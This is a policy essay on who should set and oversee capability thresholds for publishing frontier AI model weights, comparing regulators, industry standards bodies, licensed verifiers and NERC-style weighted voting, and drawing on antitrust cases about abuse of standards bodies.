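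Nobody can be sure that new tasks are as difficult as the old ones just by reading them, so when the body files a change, it should include the results of a trial run on existing models. If a model that failed the old test passes the new one, the change should get a full review.

This is justifiably stricter than section 19. Under section 19, the SEC can suspend a rule that took effect on filing, but that does not undo what happened while the rule was in force. This is acceptable for a fee, because FINRA can stop charging it, but a mistaken cut-off that lasted 60 days could let developers release several dangerous models whose weights could not be recalled.

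The supervisor needs a deadline for deciding whether to approve a lower cut-off, because the older, looser rule applies until it decides. Section 19 also allows the SEC to put a rule into effect summarily when investors need protection, and an AI supervisor should have the same power for urgent dangers. If the review takes five working days, the temporary rule in the earlier example would take effect on about day 71.

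### Choosing the supervisor

The candidates differ most in what they already know how to do.

| Candidate | Relevant experience | Secret information | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEC | Long record of supervising SROs, no expertise in testing AI | Lacks the clearances and facilities for cyber and biological work | Would depend on others to judge the tests |
| CAISI, in the Commerce Department | Already tests advanced models, but has not been a regulator | Needs secure access to classified computing | Would need new powers and more staff |
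| A new agency | None, unless it takes over CAISI's testers | Would have to build or borrow facilities | Could take years to set up |

Secrecy is a larger problem for AI than for finance. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Vinh Nguyen, Elham Tabassi and Kat Duffy call a FINRA-style body under the SEC a reasonable option. But they point out that no FINRA examination has ever produced a finding that was itself a national-security asset. An AI evaluator would soon produce such findings, and its access to unreleased models would make it a valuable target for spies.

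The supervisor could publish the annex's cut-off, number of attempts and marking method so that developers could object to them, but it would have to keep the tasks secret. Some officials would therefore need clearance to examine the tasks. A supervisor without such officials could do little more than check that the paperwork was complete.

Thomas favors building on CAISI's pre-release model testing and interagency coordination to create a full supervisor within the Commerce Department. It would be separate from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the non-regulatory standards agency that now houses CAISI. OpenAI also wants a stronger CAISI, with a director who reports to a senior Cabinet official, faster hiring, and staff and data from the national-security agencies. But OpenAI would keep CAISI as an evaluator and leave release decisions to developers.

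Thomas rejects several other candidates. He thinks the FTC and the Federal Communications Commission carry political baggage, and that multi-agency committees have proved cumbersome. He also thinks the Energy Department has no regulatory culture and the Treasury is too far from the technology. He admits that the Commerce Department leans toward industry.

In the past, Congress might have chosen an independent commission such as the SEC to keep politics out of these decisions. Thomas argues that after *Trump v. Slaughter*, a case about the firing of an FTC commissioner, the President can remove the heads of independent agencies at will, so independence is no longer a reason to prefer one agency over another. He would rely on the industry body's board for independence instead, because the President cannot remove its members.

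That protects the drafting of thresholds better than their approval. A President who disliked a strict threshold could replace the supervisor's leaders until someone approved a looser one. Written reasons and judicial review would help only if a court could act before developers published the weights. The statute could delay any relaxation for 60 days after approval to allow time for a lawsuit. This would sometimes hold back harmless models, but only for two months.

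Politics could also make the threshold too strict. The Commerce Department forced Anthropic to disable Fable 5 in mid-2026, and a supervisor there could use the threshold as a bargaining tool against a company the administration disliked. The supervisor's written reasons would at least give that company something to challenge in court.

CAISI seems the best of these options for a weights threshold. Its staff could learn to process rule filings more easily than the SEC could learn to judge a cyber test. A new agency might not open until models had advanced by several more doublings.

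### A body without a supervisor

The Standards Authority for Frontier AI would have no government oversight under its current plan, so its rules could take effect as soon as members adopted them. In the earlier example, that would be day 64 instead of day 245 with a review like FERC's. It would also avoid the nondelegation problem, because the government would not be giving it any power.

But it could bind only its members, and no agency would catch a rule they wrote for their own benefit. The members would also face antitrust law without an exemption from Congress.

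The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts often accept common standards because they help buyers, for example by making products work together. An agreement among competitors not to release a product is legally riskier because it reduces what buyers can get. Free weights compete with paid hosted models, so if three companies that sell hosted access agreed not to publish weights, a customer could argue that they were protecting their prices and using safety as an excuse. Private plaintiffs who win antitrust cases can collect three times their losses.

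A safety motive may not be a defense. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended their ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low prices would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the argument because the law does not let an industry decide for itself that competition is harmful. AI companies could reply that a weights threshold is narrower, since it covers only dangerous models and leaves developers free to compete on price. That argument is stronger than the engineers' was, but a company's lawyers might still advise against relying on it.

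Members could lower their antitrust risk by agreeing only on how to test models and publish results, leaving each company to decide alone whether to release its weights. Ball (2025) warns in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that even sharing test information can raise antitrust problems. He suggests that a third party, either a government office or a private governance body, could pass the information between competitors. Agreeing only on testing and publication is safer than promising to withhold weights, but it leaves no common rule against releasing them after a bad test result.

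OpenAI has asked the government for legal certainty so that developers can work together on safety. Its examples all involve sharing, such as exchanging threat intelligence and evaluation methods. A joint duty to withhold a product would need broader legal protection.

Thomas sees a way to get some protection without waiting for Congress to create a full regulator. The President could use the Defense Production Act, a law for mobilizing industry, to sponsor a voluntary agreement that is exempt from antitrust liability. The industry body would submit its testing guidelines to CAISI for approval, and the government could limit its AI purchases to companies that follow the approved standards. That limit would put pressure on a company with large federal contracts, but it would do little to influence a developer that gives its weights away and sells nothing to the government.

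### Several licensed verifiers

Ball proposes that the government authorize several private organizations instead of a single industry body. Developers could volunteer to be overseen by one of them. The organization would certify that a developer met a heightened standard of care, and in return the developer would be protected from lawsuits over customers' misuse of its models. The organizations would compete on cost, technical standards and ways of checking compliance.

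Competition among verifiers could produce better tests, since a verifier could adopt a new one without persuading every company in the industry. It could also produce easier tests, because developers would have a reason to pick the verifier most likely to pass their models. Ball's proposal includes safeguards against this. But one lenient verifier would be enough to allow the release of a dangerous model's weights, so all verifiers would need a common minimum threshold, which somebody would still have to set and revise.

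Ball is skeptical of rules based on individual models, partly because developers update their models almost weekly, and he would regulate the company instead. Frequent updates are less of a problem for published weights, because each release is a fixed file that an evaluator can test before it goes out. In 2025 Ball thought the benefits of open models at the frontier probably outweighed their added risks, but that this balance could change. He left the decision to whatever governance system emerged.

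The Cato article favors a network of private bodies divided by type of danger. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency might supervise a body for cyber risks, and the Department of Health and Human Services one for biological risks. CAISI would define the thresholds that bring a model into the system and set a minimum level of testing for all the bodies. A developer that wanted to publish a general-purpose model would presumably need approval from both bodies, which is reasonable because either danger is enough to justify withholding the model. The article suggests that Congress decide whether a developer may deploy a model with temporary safeguards during an appeal. Any such permission would have to exclude publishing the weights.

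California has tried a much weaker version of licensed verification. Its Senate Bill 813 began in 2025 as a proposal close to Ball's plan. *Multistakeholder regulatory organizations* (California Senate Judiciary Committee, 2025) describes a bill that would have given developers civil immunity if a private organization chosen by the Attorney General had certified their model. *California AI Standards and Safety Commission* (California Office of Senate Floor Analyses, 2026) names Fathom, where Ball was a fellow, as the bill's source. By January 2026, the bill proposed a state commission on AI standards.

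The law that Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026 contains neither the immunity nor the commission. Its text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), instead requires the state's Government Operations Agency to publish criteria by 1 January 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations", which assess the risks of AI systems. The agency must consider existing standards and hold working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing companies.

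Each organization proposes its own benchmarks and methods when it applies. The agency decides whether the applicant is qualified and can develop grounds for ending its designation. The law does not require the agency to set a capability threshold or to approve each change to a test. An organization reports its methods and any changes to its application once a year, with the first report due at least 12 months after designation. An organization can therefore change a test quickly, and the state may not learn of the change for months.

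Developers do not have to use these organizations. If they do, they can pay the evaluator directly, as long as the payment does not depend on the result. An audit that follows a standard identified under the law can count as evidence if someone later sues over harm from the model, but it does not decide the case. This gives a developer some reason to get its model tested before publishing the weights. If the model does badly, the law does not stop the developer from publishing the weights.

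## Who gets a vote?

California's verifiers can change their tests without a vote, but an industry body that sets one threshold for all its members has to decide whose approval a change needs. NERC puts its standards to a vote of the whole electricity industry, while FINRA leaves the decision to a small board.

### How NERC counts votes

NERC sorts its voters by role into ten segments, including transmission owners, power generators, large electricity buyers, small customers and regulators. For each segment, it divides the votes in favor by all the votes that count, leaving out abstentions and unexplained votes against. It then averages these fractions across the segments that voted, and the average must be at least two-thirds. A ballot also needs a 75% response to be valid, and abstentions count toward that.

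In *Weighted Segment Voting Examples* (2024), NERC applies the formula to an invented ballot.

| Segment | For | Against | Fraction in favor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transmission owners | 200 | 40 | 0.833 |
| Regional grid operators | 8 | 2 | 0.800 |
| Suppliers to retail customers | 60 | 35 | 0.632 |
| Utilities that rely on others' lines | 50 | 20 | 0.714 |
| Generators | 7 | 10 | 0.412 |
| Brokers and marketers | 6 | 4 | 0.600 |
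| Large customers | 0 | 0 | Not counted |
| Small customers | 0 | 0 | Not counted |
| Regulators and other government bodies | 8 | 2 | 0.800 |
| Regional reliability organizations | 7 | 3 | 0.700 |
| Total | 346 | 116 | 5.491 |

In a simple count, 74.9% of voters support the standard. The weighted result is 5.491 divided by 8, or 68.6%, which is barely enough to pass. (A note beside NERC's table gives 0.677, apparently a misprint.) The weighted figure is lower because transmission owners cast more than half of the votes in favor, but their segment counts no more than the generators' segment, where most voters oppose the standard.

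Each voter in a small segment therefore has much more influence. The standard would fail if three of the seven generators in favor changed their votes, or if 38 transmission owners did.

In NERC's second example, a standard fails despite 83% weighted support because only 177 of the 275 people who signed up to vote returned a ballot. In practice, NERC keeps voting open until enough people respond, so opponents who don't vote can delay a standard but probably can't block it.

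### The discount for small segments

Before NERC adjusted its formula, a segment with one voter had the same weight as a segment with 250. After more than 30 ballots, NERC's Standards Committee noticed that a lone voter sometimes controlled 11% of the result, while a voter in a crowded segment might control 0.2%. FERC's *Order on Petitions for Rehearing and Clarification; Order on Compliance Filing* (2006) records the complaints that followed and NERC's solution, which its voters approved by 181 to 15.

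NERC's manual gives each voter in a segment with fewer than ten voters a tenth of a full segment's weight. If four large customers vote, their segment counts as 0.4 of a segment, and NERC reduces the total it divides by to match. The second published example applies this rule to five of the ten segments.

The regional grid operators asked for an exemption from the rule when FERC gave them their own segment. NERC refused, arguing that the rule should apply to every segment, and FERC agreed. An AI body should expect similar requests, because there are only a handful of leading developers and none of them will want their segment to carry only half the usual weight.

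### An invented AI ballot

Suppose an AI body uses NERC's formula to vote on a strict cyber threshold for withholding weights. The segments and votes below are invented.

| Segment | For | Against | Weight | Weighted support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-weight developers | 5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Open-weight developers | 1 | 5 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Companies that deploy AI | 6 | 4 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Independent evaluators | 8 | 2 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
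| Public-interest groups | 9 | 1 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| Total | 29 | 12 | 4.1 | 2.9 |

The threshold passes with 2.9 out of 4.1, or 70.7%. If two deployers change sides, so that their segment splits 4–6, support falls to 65.9% and the threshold fails.

No segment here has more than ten voters, so every vote has the same weight, and any two supporters could defeat the draft by switching sides. But the deployers are the most evenly divided, so both groups of developers would probably focus most of their lobbying on them. A bank or a hospital that had never thought much about model weights could end up deciding whether developers may publish them.

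The discount matters more when a segment is very small. Suppose only two open-weight developers had joined, and both voted against the original draft. The draft would fail with 66% if every segment had full weight, but pass with 75.7% under the discount. The discount stops a tiny group from vetoing a safety rule, but it also leaves very little say to the companies whose products the rule restricts.

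Even when the open-weight developers have six members, the threshold passes with five of them voting against it. There is a good case for this, since most of the people a dangerous model might hurt are not developers. But in a voluntary body, those five can leave and keep publishing weights as before. The CA/Browser Forum avoids this by requiring separate majorities from certificate issuers and browser makers. In this example, the same rule would give open-weight developers a veto. It seems a voluntary body must choose between a weaker threshold and one that binds fewer of the companies it is meant for.

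### Companies that fit several segments

NERC gives a corporate group one vote in each segment it qualifies for, so a utility that generates power, owns lines and serves customers gets three votes. NERC argued that people who know each line of business should be able to vote on standards that affect it. The aluminum company Alcoa replied that affiliates would vote for the interests of the whole corporation, so the rule simply gave large groups more votes. FERC sided with NERC.

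Alcoa's objection would be stronger in AI because OpenAI and Google could each claim to be both an open-weight and a closed-weight developer. OpenAI sells hosted models and has published gpt-oss, and Google publishes the weights of its smaller Gemma models. If both companies joined both segments and supported the threshold in each, the ballot that failed with 65.9% would pass with 67.4%.

NERC partly addresses this by restricting who can join a segment. To join the one for utilities that rely on others' lines, a company must depend "primarily" on those lines, because otherwise companies with a minor interest could outvote the rest. An AI body could similarly reserve the open-weight segment for developers that publish the weights of their most capable models. Giving each corporate group one vote in total would be simpler, but a company like Google would then have to choose which of its businesses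 to represent.

The quorum rule can also let a group block a draft by not voting. If all 11 developers in the original ballot voted against a draft that everyone else supported, it would still pass with 30 votes out of 41. But if the developers returned no ballots, only 73% would have responded, and there would be no quorum. Keeping the vote open, as NERC does, is a poor remedy when a test might be out of date in a year. The AI body could instead set a second deadline, then leave anyone who still hasn't responded out of the quorum count.

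### A ballot or a board

A broad ballot lets the people who will have to follow a rule reject a bad draft, and they do. NERC's *Board of Trustees Mid-year Meeting* (2026) gives the results for a revision of the substation standard that NERC first wrote in 77 days. The first draft won 11.67% of the weighted vote in July 2024. Later drafts won 47.37%, 57.27%, and then 79.21% in May 2026. Support for a standard on reporting faults at solar plants and similar equipment rose from 32.34% in 2023 to 91.37% in January 2026.

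The drafting teams changed these texts in response to comments, so the final versions are probably better than the first drafts. But the substation revision took almost two years to get from its first ballot period to a passing vote. If an AI committee's new test took that long to pass, the models it was written for would be long out of date by then.

A board can decide in one meeting. FINRA's board has 12 public governors and 10 industry governors, according to Thomas. Public governors cannot have a material business relationship with a member company, while industry governors must have a current or recent association with one. Thomas wants an AI body to work similarly, with technical staff drafting the rules and the board approving or rejecting them.

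He would have member companies elect the industry governors together. Giving each company its own seat might be necessary at first, but he thinks it would make the board too large and let one company more easily push a rule that suits it. Independent governors would outnumber industry governors by two or three. All governors would serve staggered terms of more than four years, and only the board could remove them.

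Public governors hold only a narrow majority on FINRA's board. If the board decides by simple majority, the ten industry governors need only two public governors to win a vote. A 13-seat AI board with eight independent governors would have the same weakness. Thomas would also give the industry a say in choosing the independent governors, by requiring each candidate to win separate majorities of the sitting industry and independent governors. He argues that this would produce people whom both sides respect. It might, but it would also let the industry reject anyone with a reputation for favoring strict thresholds.

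If every industry seat goes to the candidate with the most votes, a majority of member developers can fill all of them. For example, if five of nine members sell only hosted models, those five can leave open-weight developers with nobody on the board. Thomas doesn't specify an election method. Reserving at least one seat for open-weight developers, or allocating the industry seats in proportion to the votes, would solve this.

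A board vote also draws fewer objections than a ballot, so 22 governors might miss a mistake that one of several hundred engineers would have noticed. The board could reduce this risk by publishing staff drafts for comment and answering the comments before it votes. This would let people outside the board point out mistakes without giving them the power to block the rule.

NERC is itself moving partway toward a board. As Curry describes the plan, a body of around 24 voters, with fewer segments, will replace NERC's open ballots. NERC will also abolish its Standards Committee, to which each of the ten segments elects two members. Its board expects to vote on the new rules in the spring of 2027. The American Public Power Association (2025), whose members are publicly owned utilities, asked NERC to keep the industry's role in balloting and to produce data showing that each change would save time.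 The request was reasonable, given that NERC's 2023 changes saved little time.

### Who counts as a member

Thomas would have the government supervisor decide which companies belong before anyone votes, because existing members would have an interest in drawing the boundary to suit themselves. The supervisor would set and update the compute threshold for membership, and could designate as a member any company that had plainly arranged its business to avoid joining. Thomas wants the criteria to include startups that develop new models, so that somebody represents their interests.

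The type of membership threshold affects who gets a vote. A startup with little revenue that trains one very large model and gives it away would qualify under a compute threshold. It might not qualify under the financial measures that Anthropic prefers, in which case open-weight developers would have one fewer vote.

SAFA has no supervisor to draw this boundary. In September, according to 李, its planners had not decided how membership would work. Some people in the industry feared that SAFA would become a barrier to entry and that open-weight developers would struggle to help write its standards.

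SAFA's first evaluations will probably leave out Meta and many open-weight developers, but these companies could still have a vote. Testing Meta's models is a low priority if they are not yet capable enough to be dangerous. But if Meta and the open-weight developers have no part in writing the threshold, they will first encounter it when it blocks one of their releases. They would then have good reason to call it their competitors' rule, and because SAFA is voluntary, they could ignore it.

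Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, had made a broader version of this complaint on 13 September, before SAFA's name was public. The Straits Times reported that he accused the leading American labs of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. Gomez agrees that AI needs guardrails but disputes "who writes them, who gets to participate and whose interests the rules are protecting".

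A cartel normally restricts supply to keep prices up. No known SAFA rule does that so far, so the charge goes further than the evidence. But a joint rule against publishing weights could have that effect even if adopted in good faith, and would also raise antitrust questions. Gomez's point about participation seems right to me even if "cartel" is too strong.

Under Thomas's plan, foreign companies would have to follow the rules for models they offer in the United States, but they would have no vote and no seats on the board. Thomas argues that foreign citizens can't get the security clearances needed for sensitive tests, and that Congress would never let a Chinese company vote on American rules. He adds that foreign companies already list their shares on American exchanges under rules they had no part in writing.

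These are good reasons to keep foreign developers away from secret test tasks, but weaker reasons to deny them any say in the main text, which everyone can read. A stock exchange can refuse to list a foreign company's shares, but a voluntary AI body can't stop a foreign developer from posting weights. A vote is one of the few things the body can offer in return for following the threshold. That might persuade a Canadian or French developer, though perhaps not a Chinese one.

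Other governments also have a stake. Google has suggested that these governments could accept an American body's approval of a model instead of repeating its tests. Gondwe (2026), in *Google's AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm*, warns that countries with little role in writing the standard could end up subject to it, and wants them involved from the beginning. He is writing about AI regulation in general, but the point applies to weights because people in every country can download a published model or be attacked with it.

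Thomas's plan gives no vote to companies that only use open-weight models, although they decided the outcome of the invented ballot. These companies can have reasons both to support and to oppose releasing a model's weights. A hospital may want the weights released so that it can run the model on its own machines and keep patient records private, but it may also be among the first victims if criminals use the same model to break into hospitals. These conflicting interests may make such companies better judges of a threshold than developers, who mostly know in advance which result they need.

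The public is harder to represent, because most people will never read a test annex. Gondwe wants representatives of the public interest to hold a majority on the board of the body Google proposed, and a law to require the body's funding so that the companies don't control the money. Ten public-interest groups can take part in a ballot only if they have staff who understand the tests. The body could pay for that expertise from members' fees, as long as somebody other than the members chose which groups received the money.

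### What closed-weight developers gain

A company that never publishes its weights loses nothing under a strict threshold and may gain customers. Suppose a bank pays such a company $1 million a year for a hosted model, but could run a model of similar quality with published weights for $400,000. If the threshold prevents those weights from being published, the company keeps the contract without cutting its price. It therefore has a reason to support a lower threshold than safety requires.

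The company may still be right about the danger, and a rule can be necessary even if its supporters profit from it. Nobody can recall published weights or supervise how people use them, and the companies that host the strongest models are usually the first to notice a dangerous ability. Open-weight developers have the opposite commercial interest, so their assurances deserve the same suspicion.

Knowing who benefits from a threshold can't settle where it belongs. Other voters can ask closed-weight developers for evidence that an independent evaluator can check, and look at whether these developers accept burdensome rules for themselves. Stolen weights are about as dangerous as published ones, so a company that wants its rivals to withhold models above a certain capability level should agree to protect its own models above that level against theft. If it resists doing so, safety is probably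 not its main concern.

### Two ways to abuse a standards body

Two American court cases show what companies have done when a standard threatened their sales. In *Allied Tube & Conduit v. Indian Head* (1988), Indian Head made plastic conduit, tubing that protects electrical wires in buildings, and wanted the NFPA to approve it in its electrical code. An expert panel agreed, but the proposal still needed a majority at the NFPA's 1980 annual meeting.

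Allied Tube, the country's largest maker of steel conduit, and other steel companies recruited 230 people to join the National Fire Protection Association and vote against a proposal. Allied's recruits included sales agents, employees from divisions that sold no electrical products, and a sales director's wife. The steel companies paid more than $100,000 in fees and expenses. Group leaders used walkie-talkies and hand signals to tell the recruits where to sit and how to vote. The proposal lost by 394 votes to 390.

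Indian Head appealed to the NFPA's board. The board found that the steel companies had got around the rules without breaking them, and it let the vote stand. Indian Head then sued and won, and the Supreme Court refused to give Allied immunity from antitrust law.

*American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982) shows how a company could influence the interpretation of a safety code without winning a vote. The society, ASME, writes safety codes for boilers. McDonnell & Miller dominated the market for a device that shuts off a boiler's fuel when the water gets too low, and Hydrolevel sold a competing version with a time delay. A McDonnell & Miller vice-president was also vice-chairman of the ASME subcommittee that interpreted the relevant part of the code.

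In 1971 he and the subcommittee's chairman helped plan a letter asking ASME how the code applied to a device with a time delay. ASME passed the question to the chairman, who drafted a reply suggesting that such a device was unsafe. The reply went out on ASME's letterhead, and McDonnell & Miller's salespeople used it to turn customers against Hydrolevel. The Supreme Court held ASME itself liable, even though the two men were volunteers, because they had acted with its apparent authority. SAFA's members would also lend it experts, so SAFA could be liable for what those experts do in its name.

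### Safeguards against each abuse

NERC's segments would limit the damage from a packed meeting, because a segment still counts as one however many recruits join it, but they would not prevent it. In the invented ballot that failed with 65.9%, supporters could win by recruiting one friendly deployer. The deployers would then split 5–6, and the threshold would pass with 67.2%.

A limit of one vote per corporate group is a good start, but a company could still gain votes through people who aren't corporate affiliates, such as a sales agent or an executive's wife. The limit should also cover anyone whose fees a member pays, and voters should have to disclose large customers, funders and investors. Disclosure matters for evaluators because their income may come from the developers they test. NERC closes its list of voters when the first ballot opens, which still gives people a month to join after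 seeing the draft. An AI body could require voters to register before it publishes the draft. Even a company that simply learned about a proposal late would then lose its vote, though it could still send comments.

Recusal is the obvious response to the Hydrolevel case. A committee member whose employer competes with the affected company should take no part in interpreting the rule. For example, an open-weight developer might ask whether a test is valid if the testers gave the model search tools that few attackers have. The committee's answer could delay the developer's release for months, so an employee of a company that sells hosted models should not write it.

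Recusal doesn't work as well for setting the threshold itself, because every developer has a commercial interest in where it goes. If all of them stood aside, the body would lose most of its technical knowledge. It therefore makes more sense to require recusal in decisions about a particular model, a disputed test or an exception, and to rely on balanced voting and disclosure for general rules. Thomas would have member companies lend staff to the committees that draft rules. Those staff could work on general rules but should stay out of cases that involve a competitor.

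The same problem can arise with advisers. 李 relays a list of people SAFA's planners were considering for senior jobs, some of whom had not yet been approached. One possible scientific adviser, Paul Christiano, sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation and also advises CAISI. He is a respected researcher in a small field where few experts have no ties to a developer, but he should still stand aside if SAFA judges one of OpenAI's models. Gondwe would also limit movement between the regulator and the companies it oversees. A long ban might leave an AI body short of testers, so a shorter one that covers only work on a former employer's models is probably more practical.

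The Hydrolevel scheme would have been harder to hide if ASME had published its reasons and named the people who wrote the question and the answer. Hydrolevel could then have seen at once that one of them worked for its competitor. An AI body should publish both names with every interpretation, and show the affected developer the draft first. Even if it has to keep some technical details secret, it never needs to hide who made the decision. It should also publish the main objections to each general rule. NERC's staff already report such objections to NERC's board when they ask the board to adopt a standard.

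A right of appeal helps only if those hearing the appeal can remedy an abuse. The NFPA's board recognized that the steel companies had circumvented its rules and still upheld the result. An AI body's appeal panel should be able to cancel a vote or an interpretation that someone obtained unfairly, even if nobody broke a written rule. Its members should have no stake in the result. The developer should keep the weights private until the panel decides, as it would while reviewers settle a disputed test.
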